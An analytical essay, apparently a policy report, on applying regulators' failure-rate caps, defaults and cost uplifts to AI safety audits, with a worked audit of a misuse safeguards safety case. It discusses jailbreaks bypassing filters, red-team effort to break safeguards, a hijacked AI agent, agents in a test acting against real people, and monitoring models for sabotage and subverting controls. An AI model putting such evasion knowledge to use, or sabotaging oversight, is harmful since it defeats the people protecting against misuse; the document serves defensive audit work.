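A developer who dislikes an auditor's estimate can dispute the base rate, the weight of each test and the assumed overlap between safeguards. Some regulators and government departments avoid part of this argument by deciding in advance how far to override an analyst's figures on the basis of past experience. Britain's nuclear regulator limits the reliability it will normally accept, the country's safety regulator starts from standard failure rates, and the Treasury has planners add a percentage to their cost estimates. An AI audit could borrow any of these rules, but each has drawbacks.

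### The nuclear regulator's limit

Suppose a reactor has three identical emergency cooling pumps, any one of which is enough, and each fails to start once in 1,000 demands. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion demands. Nobody could run enough tests to confirm that figure, and it would no longer hold if all three pumps had bearings from the same bad batch, because their failures would not be independent.

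Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore limits what a licensee, the company that runs the site, may claim. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), a licensee should generally claim no better than one common-cause failure in 100,000 demands. For the pumps, that is 10,000 times worse than the figure calculated by assuming they fail independently. ONR describes the limit as its judgement of the best that current data and methods could support for a simple system. For a complex or novel system, inspectors may apply a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

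A licensee can ask for a better figure, but only in exceptional circumstances and with a strong case based on good data and better analysis. The usual solution is to add a second, independent safeguard of a different kind. If the plant needs a failure rate of one in ten million, the licensee could combine a system that fails once in 1,000 demands with one that fails once in 10,000:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

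ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors, describes what makes two systems different enough. They might work on different principles, as control rods and boron-treated water do, and their parts should come from different suppliers where practicable. The guide puts the lowest failure probability that a safety case can usually claim for any single system between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Any fault likely to occur more than once in 1,000 years should have at least two different systems protecting against it.

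The guide illustrates common causes with the Fukushima accident, where a single event disrupted all the safety systems despite their differences. It also mentions a power station where poor maintenance let corrosion spread through many safety systems.

ONR's limit of 1 in 100,000 is useful, even if imprecise, as long as it is closer to the truth than one in a billion. The record of shared failures makes that very likely, so the limit is worth having even though a licensee could call it arbitrary because ONR presents it as a judgement.

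Under ONR's principles, a licensee with no reliability data should fully examine the science, review precedents from comparable circumstances and, for complex items, get an independent assessment. The review of precedents is a simple form of outside view. Where data are inadequate, the licensee should also make sure that it would notice a failure early and that the failure would do little damage, for example by inspecting parts regularly or replacing them after a fixed time.

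### New and computer-based systems

A new control system has a short record, and engineers can't predict how it will fail from the records of its parts. ONR's *Safety Related Systems and Instrumentation* (2023) tells inspectors how often to assume that such a system will cause a fault. The assumed frequency should be high enough that operating experience would soon show if it was too low. For a system that has run for two years of commissioning without a failure, the licensee could assume one failure every two years:

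Assumed failures per year = 1 / failure-free years = 1 / 2 = 0.5

Assuming one failure every two years is less cautious than it looks. If that were the true rate, two years would pass without a failure about 37% of the time. After two such years, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.5 failures a year, three times the assumed rate. The assumption mainly affects the design, because a licensee who has to make it must rely on something else for protection.

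The same guide restricts averaging failure rates across actions. Suppose a control system can take 100 different actions and goes wrong once a year. The licensee can't assume that each action goes wrong once a century, because one "rogue" action might cause nearly all the failures. The licensee must therefore protect the plant against each action separately. When it calculates the total accident frequency, however, it may spread the failures across actions with the same consequences and protection, because the total doesn't depend on which of them failed.

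An audit should treat averages for AI safeguards with the same caution, since FAR.AI found large differences between subjects.

Ordinary control instruments help run a plant, and any safety benefit is secondary. Inspectors expect licensees to assume that such an instrument fails at least once in ten years. If a safety case relies on several of them to stop the same accident, the limit of about 0.1 failures a year applies to all of them together, unless the licensee justifies each one separately. Otherwise a licensee could combine many weak claims into a very strong one.

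The international standard IEC 61511 sets a similar rule for process plants, such as refineries and fuel depots. It is the source of the limit in the fuel-tank studies, which stops a company from claiming that an ordinary control system fails on fewer than one demand in ten. The standard also stops a company from assuming that its control system causes a dangerous fault less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. To claim more than these limits allow, the company has to design, test and manage the equipment as a safety system, and can't rely on a better calculation alone.

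A report on nuclear software published by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation says it is widely accepted that a safety assessment can't be limited to testing the finished code, because the quality of the specification, design and coding also matters. A licensee who wants to claim that its software is reliable therefore has to show how its engineers built it. An AI developer would find this harder, since nobody writes a trained classifier's rules line by line. It could still show how it chose the training data and checked each update.

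### What the 2026 draft changes

In July 2026, ONR opened a consultation on a new edition of its principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026). The draft keeps the reasoning that backup equipment doesn't protect against common causes of failure such as design errors, software errors or a large flood, so these limit reliability however many backups there are. But its principle on common-cause failure no longer includes the figure of 1 in 100,000. The draft also replaces the steps for missing reliability data with a general instruction to examine the relevant evidence and its limitations.

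For software, the draft calls for good production methods and an independent assessment, with more scrutiny for stronger claims. If a licensee can't show that one system is reliable enough, it may use systems based on different technologies, so that each has a lower reliability target to meet.

In its consultation document, ONR (2026) says it wants simpler principles that don't prescribe detailed methods. The document doesn't discuss the missing figure. ONR plans to publish the final version by the end of 2026, and its 2023 guide still gives inspectors the range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

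Removing the figure would give licensees with unusual designs more freedom, but inspectors would lose a simple reason to reject a claim of one in a billion. Nuclear inspectors may have enough experience to manage without the figure, but auditors of AI systems have much less, so a published number would probably be more useful to them than a general principle.

### Default failure rates

The Health and Safety Executive uses standard failure rates when it advises on building near hazardous sites and pipelines. Its guidance, *Failure rate and event data*, provides generic rates as a starting point, covering equipment at chemical and process sites as well as outside events such as flooding and aircraft crashes.

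An assessor may depart from a generic rate if something about the site justifies it. A specialist then recommends a new rate and records it in a note, and the assessor has to explain how they arrived at it. If the case goes to peer review, the note goes with it so that other inspectors can endorse the new rate. An assessor who keeps the generic rate doesn't have to do any of this.

Defaults are useful because published failure rates can differ widely. Risktec's *Essence of the accuracy and acceptability of failure rate data* (2018) compares five sources on gaskets, the seals between sections of pipe. The highest rate, 2.6 failures per 100 gaskets a year, is 5,200 times the lowest, 5 per million. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of failure, but an analyst who was free to choose a source could justify almost any result. The lowest rate was the one for UK land use planning,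 so a default isn't necessarily cautious.

Defaults can also go out of date. The data behind HSE's pipeline failure rates were more than ten years old when HSE commissioned the *Update of pipeline failure rates for land use planning assessments*.

Companies have a reason to argue about which failures belong in a default rate. HSE's pipeline rates include a rupture at Palaceknowe, which followed ground movement that people probably caused. UKOPA, an association of pipeline operators, suggested a method based on the thickness of the pipe wall. In its *Response to UKOPA Concerning their Issue paper* (2025), HSE calls this unrealistic because the rupture's category is for events that nobody foresaw. HSE adds that the rupture will affect the rate less as pipelines gain years of operation, unless a similar one occurs.

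HSE seems right about this. Almost any surprising failure looks like a special case once somebody has explained it, so a record that left out special cases would make the next surprise seem much less likely than it is.

### Uplifts for public projects

Governments use a different correction for the cost of large projects, based on Kahneman and Tversky's work. In reference class forecasting, which Bent Flyvbjerg developed for infrastructure, a planner takes a group of similar finished projects and works out how far each went over its budget. The planner then decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and adds the matching percentage, called an uplift:

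Corrected estimate = original estimate × (1 + uplift)

In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated uplifts, the percentages to add to cost estimates, for the UK Department for Transport. Half of the rail projects in their sample had gone over budget by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. For a railway estimated to cost £100 million, a planner who accepts a 50% chance of an overrun would budget £140 million, and one who accepts only a 20% chance would budget £157 million.

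The Treasury has asked for explicit corrections for optimism since 2003 in the *Green Book*, its guide to appraising public spending. The accompanying guidance gives a range of uplifts, or percentage increases to estimates, for each type of project, based on a review of earlier public projects. For capital costs, the upper end is 24% for standard buildings, 66% for unusual civil engineering and 200% for equipment and development projects. Planners start at the upper end and reduce the uplift only as they show that they have dealt with particular causes of overruns.

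There is some evidence that reference classes improve forecasts. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared the method with common alternatives on data from real projects, and it gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and time. This supports the method when researchers apply it to finished projects, but planners may behave differently when they know an uplift will be added to their estimate. They could lower their first estimate to compensate, or treat the extra money as available to spend.

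An uplift can also be too small. The original estimate for a planned tram line in Edinburgh was £255 million, or £320 million with the promoter's own allowance for risk. A reference class forecast added a 57% uplift to the £255 million, which gave £400 million. The tram route that opened in 2014 used parts of two planned lines and cost £776 million. The change of route makes the comparison inexact, but the uplift did bring the estimate closer to the final cost.

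### Three rules for an AI audit

An AI audit could use a cap, an uplift or a default. Suppose a developer claims that its filter misses 0.1% of harmful requests.

With a cap, the safety case has to use the developer's failure rate or the cap, whichever is higher. If the cap is 2%, the case must assume that the filter misses at least 2% of requests. This rule is easy to apply and hard to argue with, but a developer that spent a year cutting its miss rate from 2% to 0.2% would get no credit for it in the safety case. The developer might then neglect the filter, or it might build a second, independent safeguard, which could be a better use of the money.

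A cap also encourages developers to claim exactly the limit. If auditors are known to accept a 2% miss rate, a developer whose filter misses 5% may claim 2% without testing it. Auditors should therefore require evidence for every claim, even one less favorable than the cap allows. ONR likewise expects licensees to substantiate their claims about common-cause failure.

An uplift for failure rates would come from past safety cases. For each one, the auditor would divide the failure rate in actual use by the rate the developer had claimed. Suppose ten earlier cases gave these ratios (the numbers are invented):

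0.5, 0.8, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 60

The median ratio is 4, and eight of the ten ratios are 12 or lower. The auditor would raise the 0.1% claim to 0.4% for a middle estimate or 1.2% for a cautious one.

Unlike a cap, an uplift lets a better filter keep some of its advantage. But it treats careful and careless developers alike. On the cautious version, a developer that honestly reports 1% ends up with 12%, while one that carelessly reports 0.01% ends up with 0.12%. Developers would soon learn to report lower figures. The auditor should also apply the uplift only to the developer's original figure, because applying it to a figure already combined with a base rate would correct for the same optimism twice. ONR's draft warns about a similar problem and suggests checking whether several cautious assumptions have become too cautious together.

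A default would assign a standard failure rate to each kind of safeguard. If earlier filters missed 20% of harmful requests, the safety case would use 20% until the developer justified a lower rate in writing and an independent reviewer endorsed the justification. This rule rewards real improvement more than the others do, because a developer with good evidence can get full credit for the improvement.

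The drawback is that developers will argue about classification. A developer could say that its filter is a "reasoning monitor" and that the record of classifiers doesn't apply. In its draft, ONR tells licensees not to split similar faults into smaller groups to avoid having to protect against them. An audit could adopt the same principle, for example by giving a new kind of safeguard the worst default among the kinds it resembles until it has its own record. The audit would also need a rule for filters that are worse than average, since their developers would gladly accept the default. If a developer's own tests show a miss rate of 30%, the safety case should use that figure even if the default is lower.

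All three rules can make an audit too strict. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, Bassett and colleagues, 2025) names risk aversion as the first of three regulatory causes of high cost and delay in the nuclear sector. Government guidance for the industry, *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, says that people struggle to decide when "enough evidence is enough", and that this sometimes leads to excessive caution, which can increase another risk or reduce a project's benefits. In AI, an unreachable standard could delay a well-protected model while people keep using a worse one. Every limit should therefore state what evidence would justify relaxing it.

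Defaults seem the best choice for individual safeguards, because the developer can replace them with its own measurements. A cap makes more sense for several safeguards working together, because multiplying their failure rates produces the most implausible claims. A developer that claims its layers all fail together less than once in 1,000 attacks is claiming more reliability than ONR might allow for a complex or novel system in a nuclear plant. Uplifts can't be set yet, because nobody has compared the failure rates claimed in a set of AI safety cases with what happened afterwards.

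### The record a cap would need

To set a cap from evidence, an auditor needs to know how well the best comparable safeguards have performed. The record should cover every safeguard of a given kind, including those that held, and show for each one:

- what it protects, which model it uses and the dates of each version
- how many hours skilled people spent attacking it, with which automated tools, and whether they succeeded
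- when it was off or did not cover part of the traffic, and how long that lasted
- which other safeguards the same attack defeated

The amount of data needed depends on what the cap covers. For lapses, one developer could collect enough in months. If it checks at 3,000 random moments and finds the filter working every time, the rule of three puts the chance that the filter is off below about 0.1%. Similar records from several developers would show whether that rate is typical or unusually good.

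To support a limit of 1% a year on the chance that somebody finds a general way past a filter, auditors would need about 300 years of operation without a bypass, added up across different filters. For a limit of 10%, they would need about 30 years. Filters that share a base model would count for less, since one attack might defeat them all. These totals also hold only if attackers don't improve, and automated tools are already making attacks easier.

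AISI's and GAO's testers got past the safeguards on every system in their published results. For now, the evidence doesn't support letting any developer claim that a filter alone will stop a skilled attacker who keeps trying for several days. A developer could still claim that its filter will delay such an attacker, but for no longer than the longest time comparable filters have lasted in tests.

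To cap the protection that a safety case may claim from combined safeguards, auditors need records of how often the same attacks defeat more than one safeguard. Suppose testers collect 200 attacks that beat one developer's filter, and 90 of them also get past its monitoring team. The team then misses 45% of the attacks it most needs to catch, those the filter didn't stop, even if it misses only 1% of harmful activity overall. With results like these from a dozen developers, auditors could base the cap on the lowest overlap that any developer had achieved.

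Until that record exists, any cap will rest on judgement, as ONR's does. Auditors should say so and give each cap an expiry date. Pipelines change slowly enough for HSE to use ten-year-old data, but a cap for AI filters could be out of date within months.

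## A worked audit of a safeguards safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum, Robert Kirk and colleagues published in 2025, argues that safeguards can keep the risk from misuse of an AI assistant below a set level. It suits a worked audit because its argument runs from red-team results to an estimate of risk. But the developer is hypothetical, and the paper gives neither red-team results nor a figure for acceptable risk. An auditor has to supply both, so the numbers labelled "illustrative" are invented, and the verdict applies only to the hypothetical developer.

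### The threat and the safeguards

The case is about novices, meaning people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice's project counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. The authors don't name the harm, though some of their evidence mentions pathogens. Their top-level claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of a class of large-scale harms above a threshold, and it rests on three others:

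- C1: The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- C2: If the developer keeps its safeguards in place and follows its policies, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
- C3: The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as people use the assistant.

The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and runs one classifier on requests and another on answers. It checks users' identities, bans those who keep making suspicious requests and reports the worst to the police. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets that a novice could afford, and retrains its models on known jailbreaks every 24 hours.

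### From red-team hours to risk

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the route. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). This produces a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests the assistant had fulfilled for them after a given time.

When red-teamers would have lost an account, the developer tells them and adds a time penalty instead of imposing a ban, which would interrupt the test. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks.

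The developer puts the combined curves into what the authors call an uplift model, which estimates how much risk the assistant adds. Suppose a novice would ask an unprotected assistant 100 questions at two a day, which takes 50 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 12 days, the novice reaches the same point on day 62. The model gives that novice the same chance of success on day 62 as an unhindered novice has on day 50:

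p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is how many the novice makes per day, and E(r) is the time spent evading safeguards. The functions p_pre and p_post give the chance of success without and with safeguards. Safeguards reduce risk in this model because some novices give up before day 62.

The yearly risk in any scenario is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

- *a* is the number of attempts per year.
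- *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- p(t) is the chance of success after time *t*.
- f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep going.

The added risk is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant appears to contain a misprint, since it uses the success curve for an unprotected assistant. An auditor who programmed the formula as printed would subtract far too much, and even a weakly protected model would seem to add no risk. The paper's definitions make the intended curve clear.

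### The plan for when safeguards weaken

The developer's policy is to release the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keep red-teaming after release, and correct a dangerous deployment within one month. Correcting it could mean strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

To check whether a one-month response is fast enough, the authors simulate a sudden universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. This worst case is realistic because AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that universal jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In the simulation, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because attempts take a long time, so the authors conclude that a month is fast enough.

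The month starts when the developer identifies the problem, so the argument also depends on an unstated claim that the developer notices the jailbreak within two months.

### Where the case already guards against optimism

The safety case describes a very cautious red-teaming exercise. Red-teamers may tackle the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, and may submit as many answers as they like within a rate limit. They earn more for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the company. The developer drops red-teamers who do much worse than the rest. It also keeps the requests secret from the staff who build the safeguards, so they can't tune the filters to the test.

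The paper says that some of the uplift model's assumptions "are false", but that all of them "can be made conservative". It excludes harms that need only a few answers or a few days, because the developer couldn't respond in time. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI's summary of the work, presents the argument as one possible approach.

One feature of the test may not be conservative, although the authors call it that. During the test, the developer patches known jailbreaks after every three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. In real use it patches only every 24 hours, so the tested safeguards are stronger than the deployed ones. The authors reply that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. But a novice who finds a working jailbreak on Monday could ask a hundred questions before Tuesday's patch and use the answers for months.

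### Three claims to audit

The audit concentrates on effort, response and upkeep, because the conclusion could fail if any of them is badly wrong. If getting past the safeguards takes little effort, the risk may be too high from the first day. If the response is slow, one public jailbreak could make the risk too high. If upkeep fails and the safeguards are off, they don't reduce the risk, however strong they are.

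C1 matters just as much, but failure records can't test it, so the finding has to state it as an assumption.

| Claim | Case's assumption | Reference classes | Base-rate range | Adjustment for the case's evidence | Audited value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort a novice needs to get past the safeguards | 300 hours (illustrative) | AISI's expert tests, GAO's covert tests | 10 minutes to 12 hours of testers' time | Half the weight goes to the developer's red team, and novices take three times as long as experts (both illustrative) | 137 hours (illustrative) |
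| Time from a public jailbreak to a fix | One month after detection, with no figure for detection | AISI's repairs to its own test security, open-source software flaws | One month to more than five | None, because there are no drill results | 2.5 months (illustrative) |
| Share of the time that safeguards are off | 0% | Fire sprinklers, filters with hourly automatic tests | 0.001% (illustrative) to 5% | None, because there are no logs | 2% (illustrative) |

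#### Effort

AISI's seven-hour test is the closest match, because it involved biological misuse and a well-defended model. Seven hours is also among the longest times in the published record, so choosing it favours the developer. AISI expects a novice to take "far longer" than its experts. Its testers can also have advantages that novices lack. According to Penligent's summary of OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, AISI developed some attacks on that model within hours, but it had extensive inside access.

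On the other hand, a novice can copy or buy an expert's work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that the components of some working jailbreaks were on public sites that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes. As a compromise, the audit assumes that novices take three times as long as experts.

The same allowance has to apply to the developer's red team. The authors treat red-teamers' time as if it were novices' time, which is deliberately cautious. If the auditor kept that caution and also lowered the estimate towards the base rate, the audit would correct for the same problem twice. In novices' hours, AISI's result becomes 21 and the developer's becomes 900. Giving them equal weight on a scale of ratios yields:

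√(21 × 900) ≈ 137 hours

An ordinary average would be about 460 hours. The base rate would barely affect it, since cutting AISI's figure from 21 hours to one would lower the average by only ten hours.

FAR.AI's leaderboard can't supply the base rate for this claim because its attacks did not adapt. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Penligent reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to its launch. FAR.AI also estimates that an attacker would need more than $14,000, but that is less reassuring here because the novice in this safety case may have up to $30,000.

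#### Response

Some jailbreaks become known quickly. Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a researcher had got past Claude Fable 5's filters within two days of its launch. A novice who keeps a jailbreak secret may escape notice much longer, but then other novices can't use it. The audit uses an illustrative figure of two weeks to detect a jailbreak that is spreading.

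Repairs take longer. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's response after AI agents in one of its cyber tests took action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests and finished the first phase of repairs by 1 October, one to two months after reporting the incident in August. Open-source maintainers usually took longer than five months, but their backlog makes them less comparable, so the audit uses two months for repair.

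A developer can also wrongly believe that it has fixed a jailbreak. The Decoder reports that after AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

AISI's pause suggests a faster option. The designers of the HAWK signature scheme likewise withdrew it the day after an attack appeared. But neither group was selling a popular product, so these examples don't show that a company would act as quickly.

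#### Upkeep

For C3, the authors cite the developer's policies and argue that an outsider is unlikely to both want to remove the safeguards and be able to. The records of sprinklers and of AI companies' internal tests suggest that insiders are the bigger concern.

Safeguards also need continuous development, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025). A policy of retraining every 24 hours addresses this if staff follow it, but the case would need logs to show that they do.

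### Carrying the numbers through

Suppose the unprotected assistant adds 100 units of risk and the threshold is 20 (both illustrative). Suppose also that novices who get past the first two weeks continue for another 100 hours on average, with the same chance of giving up in every hour (illustrative). Each extra hour of effort then discourages the same share of those who remain. Ignoring the small risk that exists without the assistant, the uplift model simplifies to:

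Added risk = 100 × [off + (1 − off) × e^(−effort / 100)]

"Off" is the share of the time that the safeguards are off, and "effort" is in hours.

According to the safety case, the added risk is 5 with 300 hours of effort and safeguards that are always on. In its simulation, a universal jailbreak takes three months to push the risk past the threshold of 20. That is an average rise of 5 units a month, and the audit assumes the same rate from other starting points. The developer needs one month for the fix, which leaves two months to notice the problem, so the conclusion holds on these figures.

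With the audited values, the added risk is 27. That is above the threshold before anyone publishes a jailbreak, so under its own first policy the developer shouldn't release the assistant. Changing the values separately shows which of them is responsible:

| Values the audit changes | Added risk (threshold 20) | Time to threshold after a jailbreak | Time to a fix | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
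| None | 5 | 3 months | 1 month after detection | Holds |
| Upkeep | 7 | 2.6 months | 1 month after detection | Holds |
| Response | 5 | 3 months | 2.5 months | Holds, with two weeks to spare |
| Upkeep and response | 7 | 2.6 months | 2.5 months | Holds, with about four days to spare |
| Effort | 25 | None | 1 month after detection | Fails |
| All three | 27 | None | 2.5 months | Fails |

Effort determines the audit's verdict. Upkeep matters less than the sprinkler record might suggest, but even a 2% lapse shortens the time available for a response by more than a week.

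### Does the verdict survive other choices?

An auditor could choose GAO's tests as the reference class instead of AISI's. GAO's investigators posed as ordinary users, so the auditor doesn't have to adjust their 12 hours for novices. The auditor could also put more or less weight on the developer's red team. The table gives the added risk for each combination, assuming safeguards are off 2% of the time.

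| Reference class | 25% weight on the developer's red team | 50% weight | 75% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's experts (21 novice hours) | 59 | 27 | 5 |
| GAO's investigators (12 novice hours) | 71 | 37 | 7 |

At each of these weights, the reference classes give different estimates but the same verdict. The verdict does depend on how much weight the developer's evidence gets. The risk drops below 20 once that weight passes about 56% with AISI's tests as the reference class, or 61% with GAO's. At 75%, the audited response also arrives in time, though with less than a week to spare using GAO's tests.

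A developer's judgement of its own safeguards can be badly wrong. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers at first considered some flaws in an AI agent "useless" to attackers because of its other safeguards. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known technique and took over another user's agent in half their attempts. The red team in the safety case would deserve more weight than those engineers because it would be more independent and have its own incentives to succeed. But 75% would be generous until the auditor can see the team's results and how it obtained them.

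The allowance for novices matters just as much. If novices take four times as long as experts instead of three times, the audited risk falls from 27 to 18 using AISI's tests and equal weights, and the assistant passes. No published test shows which multiple is more accurate.

How long novices persist is also uncertain, and records of safeguard failures provide little evidence about it. If novices continue for an average of 200 hours instead of 100, the added risk is 22 even with perfect upkeep, so the developer's own figure of 300 hours is no longer enough.

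The simplified calculation also assumes that every novice needs the same effort. Suppose half of novices need 10 hours and the other half need 590. The average is still 300 hours, but the added risk is 45 instead of 5, because the quick half face almost no obstacle. The original model avoids this mistake by using a distribution of effort, and a real audit should do the same.

### Assumptions with no base rate

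The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't attract more attempts. The Next Web's report of questions about biological weapons after ChatGPT's upgrade gives some reason to doubt this. But asking questions takes much less effort than working on an attack for two weeks, so the report can't be used to estimate a rate of attempts. The auditor can still test the assumption by supposing that attempts double and the risk rises twice as fast. Starting from 5, the risk would then reach the threshold in six weeks. A fix after two and a half months would be too late, and the paper's one-month response would work only if the developer noticed the jailbreak within two weeks.

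Stored answers are a harder problem because the response plan works by cutting off help, and a novice who saved the answers still has them after the fix. One possible reply is that novices run into trouble they didn't foresee and have to come back with new questions. That seems plausible for laboratory work, where AISI found that the best models gave far better troubleshooting advice than human experts. It would be less convincing for a harm that needs only a fixed set of instructions. A test could use a harmless project to compare people who have saved answers with people who have continuous access.

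### The finding

A finding should give a verdict on each audited claim and on the conclusion, and name the evidence that would change each verdict. "Supported" means the evidence justifies the claim as stated. "Supported with conditions" means the claim holds if the developer takes specific, verifiable steps. "Not supported" means the evidence is not enough to justify the claim, which does not show that the model is dangerous.

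For the imaginary developer, the auditor could write:

- **Conclusion: not supported.** With equal weight on the developer's tests and AISI's record, the added risk is 27 against a threshold of 20. The result depends on illustrative values for how much longer novices take than experts and how long they persist.
- **Effort: not supported.** The verdict would change if an outside team confirmed the 300 hours and showed that its methods reliably break filters with known weaknesses, which could justify a weight of 75%. A trial in which novices took at least four times as long as experts would also change it.
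- **Response: supported with conditions.** The developer must show in an unannounced drill that it can restrict access within a week of detecting a universal jailbreak, and that the staff on duty have the authority to do so. With two weeks for detection, that makes three weeks in all. This would be soon enough even if attempts doubled, provided that the added risk started at 12 or less. Evidence that saved answers are nearly as useful as continuous access would change this to "not supported".
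- **Upkeep: not supported.** The developer has provided a policy but no logs. Six months of random checks showing the safeguards off less than 0.5% of the time would be enough to support a revised claim of 99.5% availability.
- **Scope.** The finding assumes that C1 is true. It doesn't cover skilled groups or harms that need only a few answers. It expires after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model or its filters.

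The expiry date is necessary because attackers improve too. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team and co-wrote the safety case, said in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress.

Upkeep logs would probably be the easiest of this evidence to collect, but they couldn't reverse the verdict, because the added risk would still be about 25 with perfect upkeep. The novice trial could reverse it, and the developer could run the trial with harmless stand-in questions. The authors already allow such questions in red-teaming if the safeguards refuse them as consistently as the real ones.

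## Who carries out the audit and what it can change

A developer can easily produce a policy requiring its safeguards to stay on, but an outsider may struggle to get the logs needed to check that they do. The developer's own staff can read the logs but may be penalised for reporting what they find. An outside evaluator is freer to criticise, though only as far as its agreement with the developer allows. A regulator can demand records from every company, if the law permits it and the regulator has staff who can interpret them.

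### Inside the developer

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published its guidelines for training safety cases. OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its performance on tasks. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review process:

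1. The safety case covers how the company trains the model to behave as intended, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the model during the run.
2. Someone who didn't write the case writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and assessing the risk independently.
3. The training team has to reply.
4. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

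The senior leader in charge of the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must start its plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent report is a good place for an outside view, because its author already has to assess the risk separately. The author could write down base rates before reading the training team's figures. Bu mentions no requirement to use failure records, but the guidelines would produce some, because they call for tamper-proof records of what AI agents do in training, tests and internal use. An auditor could use these and the alert logs to calculate how often staff responded on time.

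The main weakness is that the author, the training team and the leaders with vetoes all work for the company. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, July 2026) reported that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. A head of safety who reports to a research executive may find it hard to use a veto.

The author of a dissent report also has to be able to call a colleague's work unsafe without risking their own job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI's decision to fire them in autumn 2026 left former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme. All three deny working with outsiders beyond what their jobs allowed. Their letter gives only their side, but even a mistaken belief that critics lose their jobs could make dissent reports milder. OpenAI could reduce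 this risk by having its board's safety committee choose each author and keep a record of every dissenting estimate and veto.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's models since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). These reviews show that an outsider can find real errors and still have little visible effect on what the company does.

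The sharpest criticism came in METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

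METR's March 2026 review also used an informal outside view. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by the same model was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The absence of incidents is weaker evidence here than in the May review, because people who automated a field of research would probably announce it, whereas a model that sabotaged its developer would try to hide it. To judge how much weight those weeks deserve, an auditor would need to know how many chances for sabotage the model had and how likely monitors were to notice an attempt.

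In later, more in-depth work, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR then concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

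An auditor who read only Anthropic's public report would not have known how close the company's estimate of AI's effect on its research speed was to a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher.

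METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three of these reviews, even when it found the evidence inadequate. In March and May it reviewed revised versions of the reports, so criticism can at least lead to better documents. The reviews don't show that criticism changed a decision about a model. Outside-view auditors should treat a true conclusion with inadequate evidence as "not supported", because the same reasoning might fail for the next model.

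### The dispute over access at OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The first agreements followed in November. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo, a group that studies deception by AI models, would work within OpenAI for four months. They would check four claims:

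- Training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' controls.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

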